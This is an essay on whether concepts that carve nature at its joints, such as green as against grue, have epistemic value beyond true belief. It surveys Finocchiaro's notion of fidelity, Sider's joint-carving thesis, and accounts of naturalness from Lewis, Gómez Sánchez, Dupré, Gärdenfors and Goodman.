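# Whether concepts that carve nature at its joints have epistemic value beyond true belief

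## Two ways a belief can get things right: truth and choice of concepts

Epistemology, the study of knowledge and belief, tries among other things to explain what makes one belief represent the world better than another. The usual answer is truth, but some philosophers think this leaves out the choice of concepts. Someone can hold only true beliefs while sorting things into odd categories. For example, a chemist might group metals by atomic number while someone else groups them by the weekday on which they were first weighed, and both could keep records without a single error. Philosophers who believe that the world has divisions of its own say that the chemist's concepts "carve nature at its joints". They disagree about whether using such concepts makes anyone better off as a knower, beyond the true beliefs that person already has.

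### The jade bracelet

Finocchiaro (2022), in *Seek the Joints! Avoid the Gruesome! Fidelity as an Epistemic Value*, introduces the problem with an example in which Zhang San shows Li Si her new jade bracelet. The bracelet is green, but it is also "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented in the 1950s for a puzzle about which observations support predictions. In Finocchiaro's version, a thing is grue if and only if it is either green and observed before AD 3000, or blue and not observed before AD 3000.

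The definition joins two conditions with an "or", so a thing needs to meet only one of them. The bracelet is grue because it meets the condition about green things. It is green, and Li Si is looking at it centuries before the year 3000. It doesn't have to turn blue in 3000, because the date concerns when somebody observes the thing, not when the thing has its colour. If a green bracelet and a blue one both lie unseen in the ground until 3001, only the blue one is grue.

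So Li Si would be right to believe that the bracelet is green, and also right to believe that it is grue. Finocchiaro still thinks that she does better to believe that it is green, and he expects most people to share this intuition. He thinks this is because the concept green matches the way the world is organised more accurately than the concept grue does, and he calls this match fidelity. A belief can then get things right in two senses, by being true and by having fidelity, and the belief that the bracelet is grue gets things right only in the first.

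The example need not involve colour. In *Veritism, Naturalness, and Epistemic Significance*, Sass borrows the invented element "hydrium" from the philosopher Allan Hazlett. Something is hydrium if it is hydrogen on or before 1 January 2016, or helium after that date. Anyone who calls a helium atom hydrium today says something true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives a stranger pair of properties: being electrically charged, and being both electrically charged and not part of a fish.

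### Properties, concepts and beliefs

A property is a feature of things themselves, such as being green. Finocchiaro uses "concept" to mean a mental representation, and a belief is a larger one made up of concepts. In this debate, philosophers usually apply the word "natural" to properties. Being green is more natural than being grue, roughly because green things resemble one another in a way that grue things need not. Fidelity is the counterpart of naturalness for mental representations.

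The distinction between concepts and properties matters because there may be more concepts than properties. Someone could believe that there are vixens without believing that there are female foxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers therefore count two concepts here but only one property. There may also be fewer properties than words for them. The belief that the bracelet is grue can be true even if there is no property of grueness, because it is enough that the bracelet is green and Li Si has seen it.

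Finocchiaro assigns fidelity to concepts first because what a belief represents, and therefore how well it matches the organisation of the world, depends on the concepts in it. Li Si's belief contains the concepts bracelet and green. If grue replaced green, the belief would stay true but its fidelity would drop.

On this account, fidelity comes in degrees. A belief usually contains several concepts, some of which may match the world while others don't, and one concept can match it more closely than another. For example, the nineteenth-century mineralogist Alexis Damour discovered that "jade" covers two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite. If the bracelet is nephrite, the belief that it is jade and the belief that it is nephrite are both true, but only the second reflects the division between the two minerals. For simplicity, Finocchiaro assumes a single threshold, above which every belief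 is joint-carving and below which every belief is gruesome, but he admits that this assumption may be wrong.

He also applies fidelity outside the natural sciences. The belief that murder is wrong on Wednesdays is true, but it has less fidelity than the belief that murder is wrong, because it suggests that the day of the week matters. Beliefs about gender or race might also differ in fidelity, even if societies construct those categories.

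All of this assumes that the world has an organisation for concepts to match. Goodman himself denied this, as did Richard Rorty. Finocchiaro replies that denying it makes fidelity trivial but not incoherent, much as denying a mind-independent world makes correspondence with that world trivial. That seems a fair reason to pursue the question, though it gives a sceptic about natural divisions no reason to care about the answer.

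Other philosophers use the word "concept" differently. In *Conceptual Evaluation* (2020), Pérez Carballo asks what makes some concepts epistemically better than others, but he uses "concept" for whatever gives a mental representation its content, which he equates with the meaning of a word. Evaluating a concept in his sense means evaluating the meaning of a word such as "species" or "green", which need not involve anyone's psychology, whereas in Finocchiaro's sense it means evaluating what goes on in a particular person's head.

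### Primitive concepts

People can use a word without thinking in its terms, so Finocchiaro needs a way to identify the concepts a person thinks in, which he calls the person's primitive concepts. A concept is primitive for someone if they use it regularly and mostly use it instead of rival concepts. Where the concept came from, when the person acquired it, and whether they could define it in other terms don't matter. A mathematician who can reduce multiplication to the operation of adding one still just multiplies when she works out how many eggs to buy for breakfast, so multiplication is primitive for her.

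Primitive concepts can change. Adam, an American, moves to New Zealand, and at first he has to convert the weather forecast from Celsius into Fahrenheit before he knows whether to wear a jacket. Decades later he reads the forecast and reaches for the jacket without converting. Fahrenheit was primitive for him, and Celsius has taken its place. (The example shows how a concept becomes primitive, not how one gains in fidelity. Neither scale is obviously closer to the joints, since both put zero at a point that somebody found convenient.)

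A second story about Adam distinguishes the words people use from the concepts they think with. At a conference he meets Zilin, whose first language is Mandarin, and each practises the other's language. Zilin talks in English about visiting her "uncle" with her "sister", while thinking of them under the Chinese concepts *bobo*, a father's older brother, and *meimei*, a younger sister. Adam tells a similar story in Chinese, using the words *bobo* and *meimei* but thinking only of an uncle and a sister. Zilin's primitive concepts distinguish siblings by birth order as well as gender, while Adam's distinguish them only by gender. Some theories of meaning imply that the two of them believe exactly the same thing. Finocchiaro replies that something different is plainly going on in their minds, and that we should look at this difference when assessing fidelity.

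The account of primitive concepts fits a little awkwardly with the bracelet example. Finocchiaro grants that green is primitive for an ordinary person like Li Si, and that she understands grue by way of green. So when Li Si judges the bracelet to be grue, she is presumably thinking with the concepts of green, blue, observation and a date, most of which are respectable on their own. If only primitive concepts count, it isn't clear that her belief scores badly. Finocchiaro later imagines aliens for whom grue is primitive and who may have no concept of green at all. They provide a cleaner contrast, and so a better test of whether fidelity matters than Li Si does.

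### From Plato's carver to Sider

The image of joints comes from Plato's *Phaedrus* (265e). After discussing two speeches about love, Socrates describes two procedures that a good thinker needs. One brings scattered things together under a single idea. The other divides them again by classes, "where the natural joints are, and not trying to break any ...", as a bad carver would (Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation). His example is madness, which both speeches treated as one thing with a left side and a right side, like a body. One speech kept dividing the left side until it reached a kind of love that deserves blame, and the other found a divine love on the right. Socrates calls himself a lover of these divisions and collections "as aids to speech and thought". He is praising a method, and he leaves open whether a good division is worth having for its own sake.

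Anatomy may not fully support the metaphor of carving at the joints. *Plato's joints* examines real animal joints from the butcher's and the biologist's points of view, and concludes that there is no single natural division of the body into skeletal parts. If so, there may be more than one good way to carve even an animal.

Thinkers in many traditions have drawn similar contrasts. Philosophers of the Nyāya-Vaiśeṣika school in medieval India, for instance, distinguished genuine universals from merely nominal properties. The current debate draws most on David Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). Lewis counted any class of things as a property, however arbitrary the class, so that properties "carve reality at the joints -- and everywhere else as well". Any two things share infinitely many properties in this sense, so sharing one is no evidence that they are alike. Lewis therefore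 singled out an elite minority, the natural properties. Sharing these makes things resemble one another, and they bear on what things can cause.

Lewis was writing about properties and the philosophical work they could do. Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), extended the idea in two directions. He argued that one can ask whether any expression, even a logical one such as "there exists", carves at the joints. He also made joint-carving a standard for judging thought, writing that for a representation to succeed fully, "truth is not enough; the representation must also use the right concepts". He illustrates this with an imaginary universe of red and blue fluid whose inhabitants describe it truly but divide it along the wrong plane. In later replies to critics, Sider allows that a description in contrived, grue-like concepts can be true and in a sense even equivalent to the best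 description of the world, but he still counts it as deficient. *Carving at the Joints*, the philosopher A. W. Moore's review of the book in the *London Review of Books*, explains that on Sider's view capturing structure and telling the truth are distinct requirements, and one can accumulate truths without coming any closer to the structure.

### Kinds of value

Calling a belief better is vague unless one specifies the kind of value. On a common heuristic that Sass uses, epistemic value is the value a belief has because it corresponds to the world or represents it accurately. Practical value is the benefit that a belief or concept brings to someone's life. Adam's switch to Celsius has practical value because he now dresses for the weather without doing arithmetic, but it may have no epistemic value.

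Philosophers distinguish instrumental from final epistemic value. Something has instrumental value if it leads to something else worth having, and final value if it is worth having for its own sake. Reliability is the standard example of instrumental value. A reliable way of forming beliefs tends to produce true ones, and many philosophers think it is valuable only for that reason.

A separate distinction is between basic value, which doesn't come from the value of anything else, and derivative value, which comes from something more basic. Something with derivative value need not be a mere means, as Sylvan shows in *Veritism Unswamped* (2018) with an example from aesthetics. Appreciating a beautiful thing is good only because beauty is good; there is nothing good about appreciating trash. But appreciation doesn't reliably create more beauty, so it isn't a means to beauty. It is good as a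 fitting response to something good, so its value is both final and derivative. Knowledge might be similar. Knowing something includes believing a truth, and some philosophers hold that we value knowledge for its own sake even though all its value comes from the truth it includes.

Veritism is the view that true belief is the only basic epistemic value. Alvin Goldman, Duncan Pritchard and Sylvan have defended versions of it. Veritists can accept that knowledge, understanding and respect for evidence have epistemic value, but they hold that each gets its value from some relation to truth. Sass finds the view attractive partly because it explains a whole domain of value by a single thing. Sylvan's point about beauty lets veritists grant that fidelity has final value, as long as that value ultimately comes from truth, though they often don't go this far.

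### What the value of fidelity might be

Suppose everyone agrees that Li Si does better to believe that the bracelet is green. Sass points out that this leaves open why the belief is better. Sass accepts that a true belief about a natural property is typically more valuable than a true belief about its unnatural counterpart, but denies that naturalness is itself a basic source of the extra value.

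One possible answer is that fidelity has no epistemic value. Better concepts in physics have helped people build lasers and smartphones, a neat set of categories is pleasant to have, and it is convenient for everybody to use the same ones. If these are the only benefits, the value of good concepts is practical and the intuition about the bracelet is misleading.

Another possibility is that fidelity has epistemic value only as a means to truth. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne hold a view of this kind, on which whatever is good or bad about using a concept comes from its tendency to promote or hinder belief. Finocchiaro doesn't think this is obviously wrong, but he observes that a link with truth is part of the notion of reliability, while the notion of fidelity doesn't guarantee one. To that extent, whether joint-carving concepts lead people to more truths is an empirical question.

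Fidelity might instead have final value that derives from something else. Sass proposes that this value derives from truth by way of significance, which is how much a true belief adds to a thinker's overall picture of the world. Finocchiaro raises understanding as another possible source. If understanding something partly consists in having a genuine explanation of it, and a genuine explanation has to use joint-carving concepts, then fidelity is part of understanding and may derive its value from it. A veritist can accept this if the value of understanding derives from truth, but if understanding has basic value of its own, veritism is false.

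Sider gives the boldest answer, that the value of fidelity is basic and derives from no other value. This too would make veritism false, because an alien who thinks in terms of grue could have a true belief for each of a human's and still be worse off as a knower. Sass objects that we should be reluctant to posit basic values, since no deeper value explains them, and that we should add a second only if some case can't be explained without it. Finocchiaro places the burden of proof on veritists. He examines five ways they might trace the value of fidelity to truth or explain it away, and finds a problem in each that has no straightforward solution.

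## What makes one category more natural than another

Whether the alien who thinks in terms of grue is worse off depends partly on what makes green more natural than grue. Philosophers have given several answers, which don't always lead to the same ranking of categories.

### Short definitions

Lewis thought that a few properties are perfectly natural, and that physicists were most likely to find them. Mass and charge are the usual candidates. Other properties are natural to a lesser degree, depending on how short and simple their definitions are in perfectly natural terms. In *Naturalness by Law*, Gómez Sánchez expresses this degree as 1 divided by the complexity of the property's simplest such definition.

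The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a small example. Suppose that adjacency and charge are both perfectly natural. Write A*xy* for "*x* is adjacent to *y*" and C*x* for "*x* is charged", and compare two properties:

- being adjacent to something charged: ∃*y*(A*xy* ∧ C*y*)
- being adjacent to an uncharged thing that is adjacent to something charged: ∃*y*(A*xy* ∧ ¬C*y* ∧ ∃*z*(A*yz* ∧ C*z*))

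Here ∃*y* means "there is some *y* such that", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". We can crudely measure complexity by counting how often A and C occur. They occur twice in the shorter definition and four times in the longer one, so the degrees of naturalness are 1/2 and 1/4. Another way of counting would give other numbers, but the ranking seems right.

Green is harder because green things have very different microscopic make-ups, and there may be no finite formula in the language of physics that picks out all and only them. Sider (1995) raised this problem in *Sparseness, Immanence, and Naturalness* for any property that depends on the perfectly natural ones but has no finite definition in terms of them. Allowing infinitely long definitions doesn't help, because they would presumably all have the same infinite length. If green and grue both need infinite definitions, the measure counts them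 as equally natural, and so fails on the example people use to explain naturalness.

Sider later became more optimistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, by 2011 he expected the properties of interest to have finite definitions, though he thought a good ranking would have to consider more than the length of those definitions.

I think he was right about length, because finite definitions also give strange results. Gómez Sánchez uses the example of pain, which humans, octopuses and perhaps aliens can feel despite being physically very different. If the simplest definition of pain is a long list of physical states joined by "or", removing a few states makes it shorter. The measure then ranks "pain, except in some of the creatures that feel it" as more natural than pain. In *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws*, Wolfgang Schwarz gives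 the example of having unit negative charge, or else a mass of one kilogram unless something with unit positive charge is less than ten metres away. The definition of this property is far shorter than any physical definition of red, so the property counts as much more natural than red.

Sider's 1995 paper raises two further problems. The first is that the length of a definition depends on which logical words the language contains, and it isn't clear how to choose them, or whether "or" should count for more than other words, since properties defined with "or" tend to carve nature badly. The second is that the measure needs perfectly natural properties to start from. Sider borrows from the philosopher David Armstrong a possible world called "Onion", in which every property of a thing comes from the properties and arrangement of its parts, and so on without end. Apart from relations of space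 and time, Onion has no perfectly natural properties, so the measure would rank nearly all properties there as equally natural. Our own world might be like this. Scientists once thought that atoms had no parts, then found protons inside them, and later quarks inside the protons.

### Joints in logic

In *Writing the Book of the World*, Sider looks for joints in logic as well as in properties, and he uses "structure" for what joint-carving expressions capture. He illustrates the idea with an invented word, "schmexists". "There schmexists an F" means that some predicate in his book expresses the property of being an F, so "there schmexists a cow" is true because the book discusses cows. Sider holds that "schmexists" is to "exists" as "grue" is to "green".

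Sider identifies the concepts that carve perfectly at the joints by asking which ones the best complete description of the world can't do without. He argues that they include at least one of "and" and "or", as well as at least one of "there is something" and "everything", but not "necessarily".

Anyone who has the word "not" can define "or" from "and", because "A or B" is true exactly when A and B aren't both false, and can define "and" from "or" in a similar way. A complete description of the world could therefore use either word, and it is hard to see what fact about the world would make one more natural than the other. Thomas Donaldson makes a similar objection about "there is something" in *Reading the Book of the World* (2015). W. V. Quine showed how to replace this expression with "predicate functors", which build new predicates directly out of old ones. Donaldson concludes that Sider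 hasn't justified his claim that the ordinary expression is the joint-carving one.

Structure also doesn't rank green above grue, since the most basic description of the world would probably contain neither. In *Crash Course on Naturalness* (2024), Sider finds it hard to believe that there is always an objective answer about which of two properties, such as being money and being a rock, is more natural. He finds it easier to believe that there is an objective answer about which properties are perfectly natural. But most of Finocchiaro's examples, including jade, uncles and murder, are the kind of case Sider has doubts about.

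### Laws and scientific practice

Another approach is to define natural properties as the ones that appear in laws of nature. Lewis couldn't do this, because he had already used natural properties to define laws. For him, the laws belong to the set of truths that best combines simplicity with information about the world. This definition needs a limit on vocabulary. Suppose F applies to everything in the actual world and to nothing in any other possible world. "Everything is F" would then be extremely short, yet it would rule out every possibility except the actual one, so it would be the only basic law. Lewis avoided this result by allowing only words for perfectly natural properties. Anyone who defines naturalness through laws has to exclude F in some other way.

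Gómez Sánchez defines natural properties in stages. She uses "law" broadly, for any generalisation that captures a real pattern and that people can rely on to predict and explain, so "Spinach is iron-rich" may count. She then imagines sets of laws competing over a series of rounds, each won by the set with the best balance of accuracy, information and simplicity. A set is less simple if its words need long definitions. In the first round, those definitions can use only fundamental vocabulary. After each round, she adds the words in the winning laws to the permitted vocabulary, along with a word for "law from that round". A property is natural if it appears in the winning set of any round.

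Letting later definitions use laws from earlier rounds helps with hunger, which might involve one type of nerve cell in humans and another in Martians. Suppose an early round produces laws linking each type of cell to low energy stores and a desire to eat. A later definition can then pick out hunger as whatever state plays this role, without listing the cells. Green might also be defined briefly as having some property that, by an earlier law, makes things reflect light in a certain way. The shortest definition of grue would contain the definitions of both green and blue, so laws about grue would do worse. Sider thinks Gómez Sánchez's account of degrees of naturalness improves on Lewis's.

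Schwarz doubts that the series would produce any new laws after the first round. He argues that if the first set of winning laws contains only fundamental words, the second competition will have the same rules and the same winner, and so will every one after it. This isn't quite fair, because the second competition also allows the word for "law from the first round", which makes some new definitions possible. It is unclear whether they would be enough to produce laws about spinach.

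His other objection seems more serious to me. Suppose the laws at some stage include "all ravens are black" and "all cherries are red". Call something a "chaven" if it is a cherry or a raven, and "reck" if it is a red cherry or a black raven. "All chavens are reck" combines the information in both laws, and the two new words have short definitions. The gain in simplicity could be large enough for this gerrymandered law to replace the original two. Gómez Sánchez could penalize long definitions more heavily, but Schwarz doubts that any one setting of the penalty would exclude every such case.

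Barry Loewer goes further and does without a list of fundamental properties. On his "package deal" account, systematising the facts determines the laws and the natural properties together. According to Bhogal's *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness*, the account is attractive because it avoids a consequence of Lewis's view, that physicists could find a theory that meets every scientific standard and still be wrong about the laws because the theory's terms don't stand for perfectly natural properties. Loewer thinks it would be presumptuous for a metaphysician to tell them so.

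Bhogal's main worry is about which facts the laws are supposed to summarise. It is a fact that the grass is green, but also that it is grue, and there are far more facts about gerrymandered properties than about natural ones. Loewer suggests counting only facts stated in "scientific English" or a language that develops from it. Bhogal allows that the package deal account would still have to pick out the perfectly natural properties, since scientific English also has words such as "measurement" that don't stand for them. But the restriction excludes grue from the start, and the account was supposed to explain why grue is excluded.

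Loewer could instead appeal to the properties that an ideal scientist would use. Bhogal replies that an ideal scientist has to recognise good explanations, and that this already requires some sense of which properties are natural. For example, say that a universe is P if it began in any of the states that lead to a certain event this year. In a deterministic universe, the event happens if and only if the universe is P. But "the event happened because the universe is P" is a terrible explanation, apparently because P is gerrymandered.

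### Property clusters

So far the question has been about properties, but philosophers of biology usually ask about kinds, and the things that share a natural property need not form a natural kind. Following John Stuart Mill, many of them deny that white things form a natural kind, because white things have nothing important in common besides their colour. Green things presumably don't form one either, for the same reason, even though green is a fairly natural property.

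Richard Boyd proposed that natural kinds are "homeostatic property clusters". Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, explain that on this view the causal structure of the world makes some properties occur together in stable patterns. A biological species is the standard example. Tigers tend to have stripes and to be similar in size, teeth and hunting style. No single trait is required, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. The traits occur together because tigers breed with one another and inherit their features from common ancestors. The species can also change over time and have vague boundaries.

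One way to rank kinds is to count one as more natural than another if its members share more properties and something in the world keeps those properties together more reliably. By this test, tigers are a more natural kind than striped things. Someone who learns that an animal is a tiger can infer a great deal about it, but someone who learns only that a thing is striped can infer little, since it could be a tiger, a zebra or a deckchair.

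The test is less clear when there are several mechanisms. Tigers on Sumatra live apart from those on the Asian mainland, but all share ancestors. There may be two clusters if interbreeding counts, but there is one if common descent counts. The account also fits physics less well than biology. All electrons have the same charge and mass, but no process seems to keep each electron's properties together as breeding does a tiger's. Boyd later came to think that naturalness is relative to the aims and methods of a scientific field, and that there is more than one legitimate way to divide nature.

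### Several correct classifications

This pluralism is central to John Dupré's "promiscuous realism". He argued that people with different purposes can sort the same things differently, and that several of the resulting classifications can be equally real. In one of his examples, botanists put onions and garlic in the lily family, but hardly any cook or florist would call an onion a lily. Botanists have since moved onions and garlic to another family, but this doesn't affect his argument. Dupré held that botanists and florists group plants by different real similarities, which for florists include the look of the flowers, and that neither classification is a confused version of the other.

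A pluralist still needs a way to exclude bad categories. Usefulness for some purpose isn't enough, because someone could have a purpose that suits grue. For example, a collector who bet that every bracelet in a drawer is grue would have a reason to sort bracelets that way. Dupré can reply that a good category must also follow real similarities between things. That seems right, but it brings back the question of what makes a similarity real, which pluralism alone doesn't answer.

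Scholz and Vosgerau distinguish two ways a category can depend on minds. The species *Homo sapiens* couldn't exist without human minds, since humans have them, but humans are what they are whatever anyone thinks about them. Social categories such as money and democracy depend on minds more strongly, because nothing would be money unless people had certain beliefs. Scholz and Vosgerau therefore deny that money and democracy are objective.

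Some social concepts seem to match the social world better than others. Someone who groups coins with banknotes and bank balances, rather than with buttons, can explain why a farmer accepts any of the three for a cow. Gómez Sánchez likewise expects "person" and "city" to appear in the most powerful theories of society, which would make them natural on her account. A concept of race may match nothing if it represents a group as sharing a deep biological nature, but it may match a real social pattern if it represents the group's members as people whom others treat alike. So pluralists can agree with Finocchiaro that beliefs about constructed categories differ in fidelity.

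### Regions of a similarity space

Peter Gärdenfors, a cognitive scientist and philosopher, represents concepts as regions in a space where similar things lie close together. He proposes that a natural concept must correspond to a convex region, which has no gaps or dents because everything between any two of its points is also in the region. Researchers can apply this test to data. For example, they can construct a colour space, with the dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness, from people's judgments about which colours look alike.

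Green passes the convexity test, since any colour between two shades of green is also green. We can see why grue fails by adding a dimension for the year in which someone first observes a thing. A green thing first observed in 2990 is grue, and so is a blue thing first observed in 3200. A tenth of the way from the first point to the second, the hue is still green but the year is 3011. A green thing first observed in 3011 isn't grue, so the region for grue isn't convex.

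Convexity alone can't make a category natural, since the region for "not black" is presumably convex too, and "not black" isn't a very natural category. Gärdenfors and Igor Douven have since added principles of cognitive economy, according to which good concepts best balance informativeness with ease of use for a limited mind.

The result also depends on the choice of space. Gärdenfors himself has asked what stops people from picking a space in which their favourite properties count as natural. He answers that evolution would have eliminated creatures whose sense of similarity fit their surroundings badly. Scholz and Vosgerau reply that evolution favours useful concepts, and that these can be quite unlike the world. Human colour concepts, for example, don't divide light the way physics does. They add that the account works best for colours, tastes and sounds, whereas many scientific concepts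 are abstract and hard to trace to perception.

Scholz and Vosgerau's strongest example is fictional kinds. The concept of an orc is easy to learn and use, so it probably passes the tests of convexity and economy, but it doesn't carve nature at its joints. This is compatible with Gärdenfors's proposal that convexity is a necessary condition. It is a problem for the conditions he and Douven have been moving towards, which are meant to be sufficient as well. Scholz and Vosgerau conclude that the theory describes which concepts suit human minds, and that natural concepts are the ones people discover by interacting with the real world.

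### Goodman's entrenchment

Goodman thought the search for joints was a mistake. Grue looks artificial because its definition mentions a date, but he showed that this depends on which concepts one starts with. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and first observed before 3000, or green and not first observed before 3000. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen could define "green" as "grue and first observed before 3000, or bleen and not first observed before 3000". Green would look artificial to this person, because its definition would mention a date.

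Goodman judges a category by how people have used the word for it. People have often used "green" to draw conclusions about things they hadn't yet seen, such as the next emerald, and have hardly ever used "grue" this way. Goodman says that "green" is therefore better entrenched, and that this makes it projectible, meaning that observed cases support conclusions about unobserved ones. Sider asks whether the distinction is in the world or just in us, and Goodman's account places it in us.

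New scientific terms are a problem for Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, because a word like "quark" had no history of use when physicists introduced it. Goodman partly addressed this by allowing a new term to inherit entrenchment from older related terms. A deeper objection is that a community that had always projected "grue" would have as much reason to use it as English speakers have to use "green". Goodman could accept this, but those who believe nature has joints think the community would be missing something, even if it never noticed.

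### What this means for the value of fidelity

If Lewis or Sider is right, the joints don't depend on anyone's interests, and a thinker could miss them without finding out. Fidelity then has a fixed target, but one far removed from everyday cases like Li Si's bracelet. If green and grue both need infinite definitions, Lewis's measure gives her no reason to prefer green. Sider's view implies that two people could differ in fidelity just because one treats "and" as basic and the other treats "or" as basic. It is hard to believe that this difference would leave either of them worse off as a knower.

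The benefit of fidelity is easier to see on the accounts based on laws and clusters, where natural categories are the ones from which people can draw reliable conclusions. But this makes fidelity's value look instrumental. Gómez Sánchez expects any explanation of why naturalness matters for reasoning to mention something about us, such as our valuing truth or having certain goals. Bhogal notes that defining natural properties by what an ideal scientist would use leaves open why anyone should care about them, since one could equally define them by what an ideal astrologer would use.

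If Dupré is right, there may be no overall answer to whether the botanist or the florist has better concepts. Each set has fidelity for a certain purpose, so the value of matching joints also depends on the purpose. Some classifications are still worse than others. Sorting plants by the weekday on which someone first weighed them, for example, would help neither the botanist nor the florist.

Gärdenfors's and Goodman's views are the least favourable to the idea that fidelity has value of its own. Finocchiaro's aliens might have a similarity space in which grue is convex (Gärdenfors's condition) or a long history of projecting it (Goodman's). Grue would then be as natural for them as green is for Li Si, and she would have no advantage over them.

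These accounts may not all describe the same thing. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne suggest asking how many of the roles Lewis gave naturalness any single ranking of properties can fill. These roles include accounting for similarity, picking out laws and helping to fix what words mean. If different rankings fill different roles, a concept could have fidelity in one sense but not another, and an argument that one kind of fidelity is valuable for its own sake might not apply to the others.

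## The case that good concepts are valuable in themselves

Sider thinks that fidelity to the world's structure has basic value. He introduces the idea by imagining a universe of fluid that a flat plane divides into a uniformly red half and a uniformly blue half. The people who come across this universe overlook that plane and instead divide the fluid along a diagonal one, calling everything to the left of it "bred" and everything to the right "rue". Because the two planes cross, the bred and rue regions each contain both red and blue fluid.

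These people believe nothing false. They apply their own words correctly, and since they have no words for red or blue, they make no claims about where the red and blue regions are. Sider still finds it "almost irresistible" to say that they are making a mistake. He thinks the mistake lies in their concepts, which make them miss something about the universe.

Sider then imagines a sceptic who asks what is wrong with the diagonal plane, since all bred fluid has something in common, namely lying to the left of it. Replying that bred fluid comes in two colours doesn't help, because some red fluid is bred and some is rue. Sider can answer only that some shared features make things alike and others don't. (Colours are presumably not fundamental, so he claims only that red and blue carve at the joints better than bred and rue do.) So the example is meant to show what follows for people who already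 think the world has joints, and it won't persuade anyone who doubts that it does.

In *Reading ‘Writing the Book of the World’*, Dorr agrees with Sider that it is a good question which concepts match the world's structure, but denies that the people in Sider's example are making a mistake. He thinks their only problem is that they miss some interesting and important truths. That seems a fair description, because they lack a true belief about where the fluid changes colour. A better test would involve people who have bad concepts but miss no truths. Speakers of a language with "grue" and "bleen" come closer, because they can express in a roundabout way anything that English speakers say about green and blue things.

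### Sider's thesis

Sider writes that "it's better to think and speak in joint-carving terms". He calls joint-carving, like truth, a constitutive aim of forming beliefs, meaning that it is a standard for judging beliefs whether or not the believer has ever thought about it. A child with no views about truth still gets something wrong by falsely believing that there is a tiger in the wardrobe. Similarly, according to Sider, people can fall short by thinking in terms of grue even if they have never wondered which concepts are best.

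The thesis has a weak version and a strong one. On the weak version, it is worse to believe propositions that can't be put simply in joint-carving terms, but people may use whatever concepts they like. Someone who speaks the grue language shouldn't settle for believing that all the emeralds in a room are grue, but they may believe a longer statement, in terms of grue and bleen, that amounts to saying that the emeralds are green. On the strong version, even this person does worse than someone who simply thinks "green". Sider accepts both versions. Finocchiaro needs something like the strong one, since he treats fidelity as a feature of concepts.

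Dorr and Hawthorne find the weak version much easier to accept. They agree that speakers of a grue language would have to work harder to think of natural truths, and that the language might tempt them into false beliefs about which things are alike. But these are bad consequences of using the language, and Dorr and Hawthorne don't see how anything valuable for its own sake could depend on a person's system of representation. If the two speakers believe the same thing about the emeralds, the difference between them may seem no more important than the difference between writing a number in binary and in decimal. Sider has to reply that a representation can match the world in how it is built as well as in what it represents.

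Sider admits that the thesis is easier to find compelling than to defend, and credits the philosopher Eli Hirsch with showing this. Sider takes the value to be basic but thinks he can still support it in three ways.

One is an argument from what beliefs are for. Suppose we describe the world as a pair ⟨*E*, *R*⟩, where *E* is the set of things that exist and *R* is the set of relations that mark its real divisions. (Properties such as being red count as one-place relations.) We can describe the beliefs of a person *S* as a similar pair, ⟨*E*ₛ, *R*ₛ⟩, made up of the things and relations that *S* represents. Sider thinks that if beliefs aim to conform to the world, full success requires the pairs to be identical:

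*E*ₛ = *E* and *R*ₛ = *R*

The people in the fluid universe may have the right *E*ₛ, because they know about all the fluid. But their *R*ₛ contains bred and rue, while *R* contains whatever lies behind the division between red and blue.

A veritist will reply that being true is enough for a belief to conform to the world, and so will reject the condition on *R*ₛ. The argument also fits awkwardly with Sider's claim that the value of joint-carving is basic. If truth and joint-carving both matter because they are ways of conforming to the world, then conformity seems to be the basic value and the other two derivative. This would not help veritists, since truth would no longer be basic either.

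Sider also appeals to how people react to different kinds of truth. Scientific discoveries seem to fulfil the aims of inquiry especially well, and he thinks this is because scientists state them in joint-carving terms. Truths in scrambled vocabulary seem nearly worthless by comparison. He adds that people feel let down when they come to believe that morality or beauty is only a projection of human ways of thinking. They may still accept that murder is wrong, but the truth matters less to them because, according to Sider, they had taken morality to be part of the structure of the world. The disappointment could instead come from a worry that morality, if it is a projection, has no authority over people who project something else.

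His remaining argument uses a series of scenarios, each further than the last from how we ordinarily picture the world:

1. The world is much as people think it is, with physical objects in space and time.
2. There are only points and regions of spacetime, which have various properties.
3. There is only a wave function, the mathematical object that physicists use to describe quantum systems, in a space with an enormous number of dimensions.
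4. A computer simulation feeds people their experiences, as in the film *The Matrix*.
5. A single brain floats in empty space, and its thoughts arise by pure chance.

The belief that there is a bracelet on the table is true in scenario 1 and clearly not true in scenario 5. Sider thinks it is also true in scenario 2. In scenarios 3 and 4 it might be true if it is really about a pattern in the wave function or the computer program. So the belief may stay true until late in the series and then abruptly stop being true. But what we care about in inquiry seems to diminish gradually, and Sider thinks we have lost much of it by scenario 3. He concludes that we care about truth in joint-carving terms and not just about truth.

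The scenarios may show less than this, because the people in them also miss truths. Someone in the simulation doesn't know that there is a computer, and probably believes there isn't one. Someone in scenario 3 could learn about the wave function and would then seem to have made up for the loss, even if she still thought about tables and bracelets at home. That fits Dorr's view that people with bad concepts are only missing important truths, and the weak version of Sider's thesis, but it doesn't support the strong version.

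### From better beliefs to the value of naturalness

Sass distinguishes two claims. The extensional claim is that a true, natural belief typically has more epistemic value than its true but unnatural counterpart. For example, it is better to believe that an emerald is green than to believe that it is green or a penguin. The explanatory claim is that this difference in value exists because naturalness is itself a basic epistemic value.

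Sass accepts the extensional claim only for typical cases. One reason is that nobody has a full list of what makes a belief unnatural, so a few examples can't establish that natural beliefs are always better. Sider would say they are necessarily better, but the clearest way to reach that conclusion is to assume the explanatory claim, which is in dispute. The argument for the explanatory claim therefore has to be an inference to the best explanation. If natural beliefs are usually better, perhaps the simplest explanation is that they have an extra source of value.

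Some philosophers apply a similar explanation directly to concepts. According to Pérez Carballo, the orthodox view is that one concept is epistemically better than another because it corresponds to a more natural property. He objects that if the most natural properties are the fundamental ones, this view makes the concepts of physics better than those of psychology, whatever a psychologist is trying to find out.

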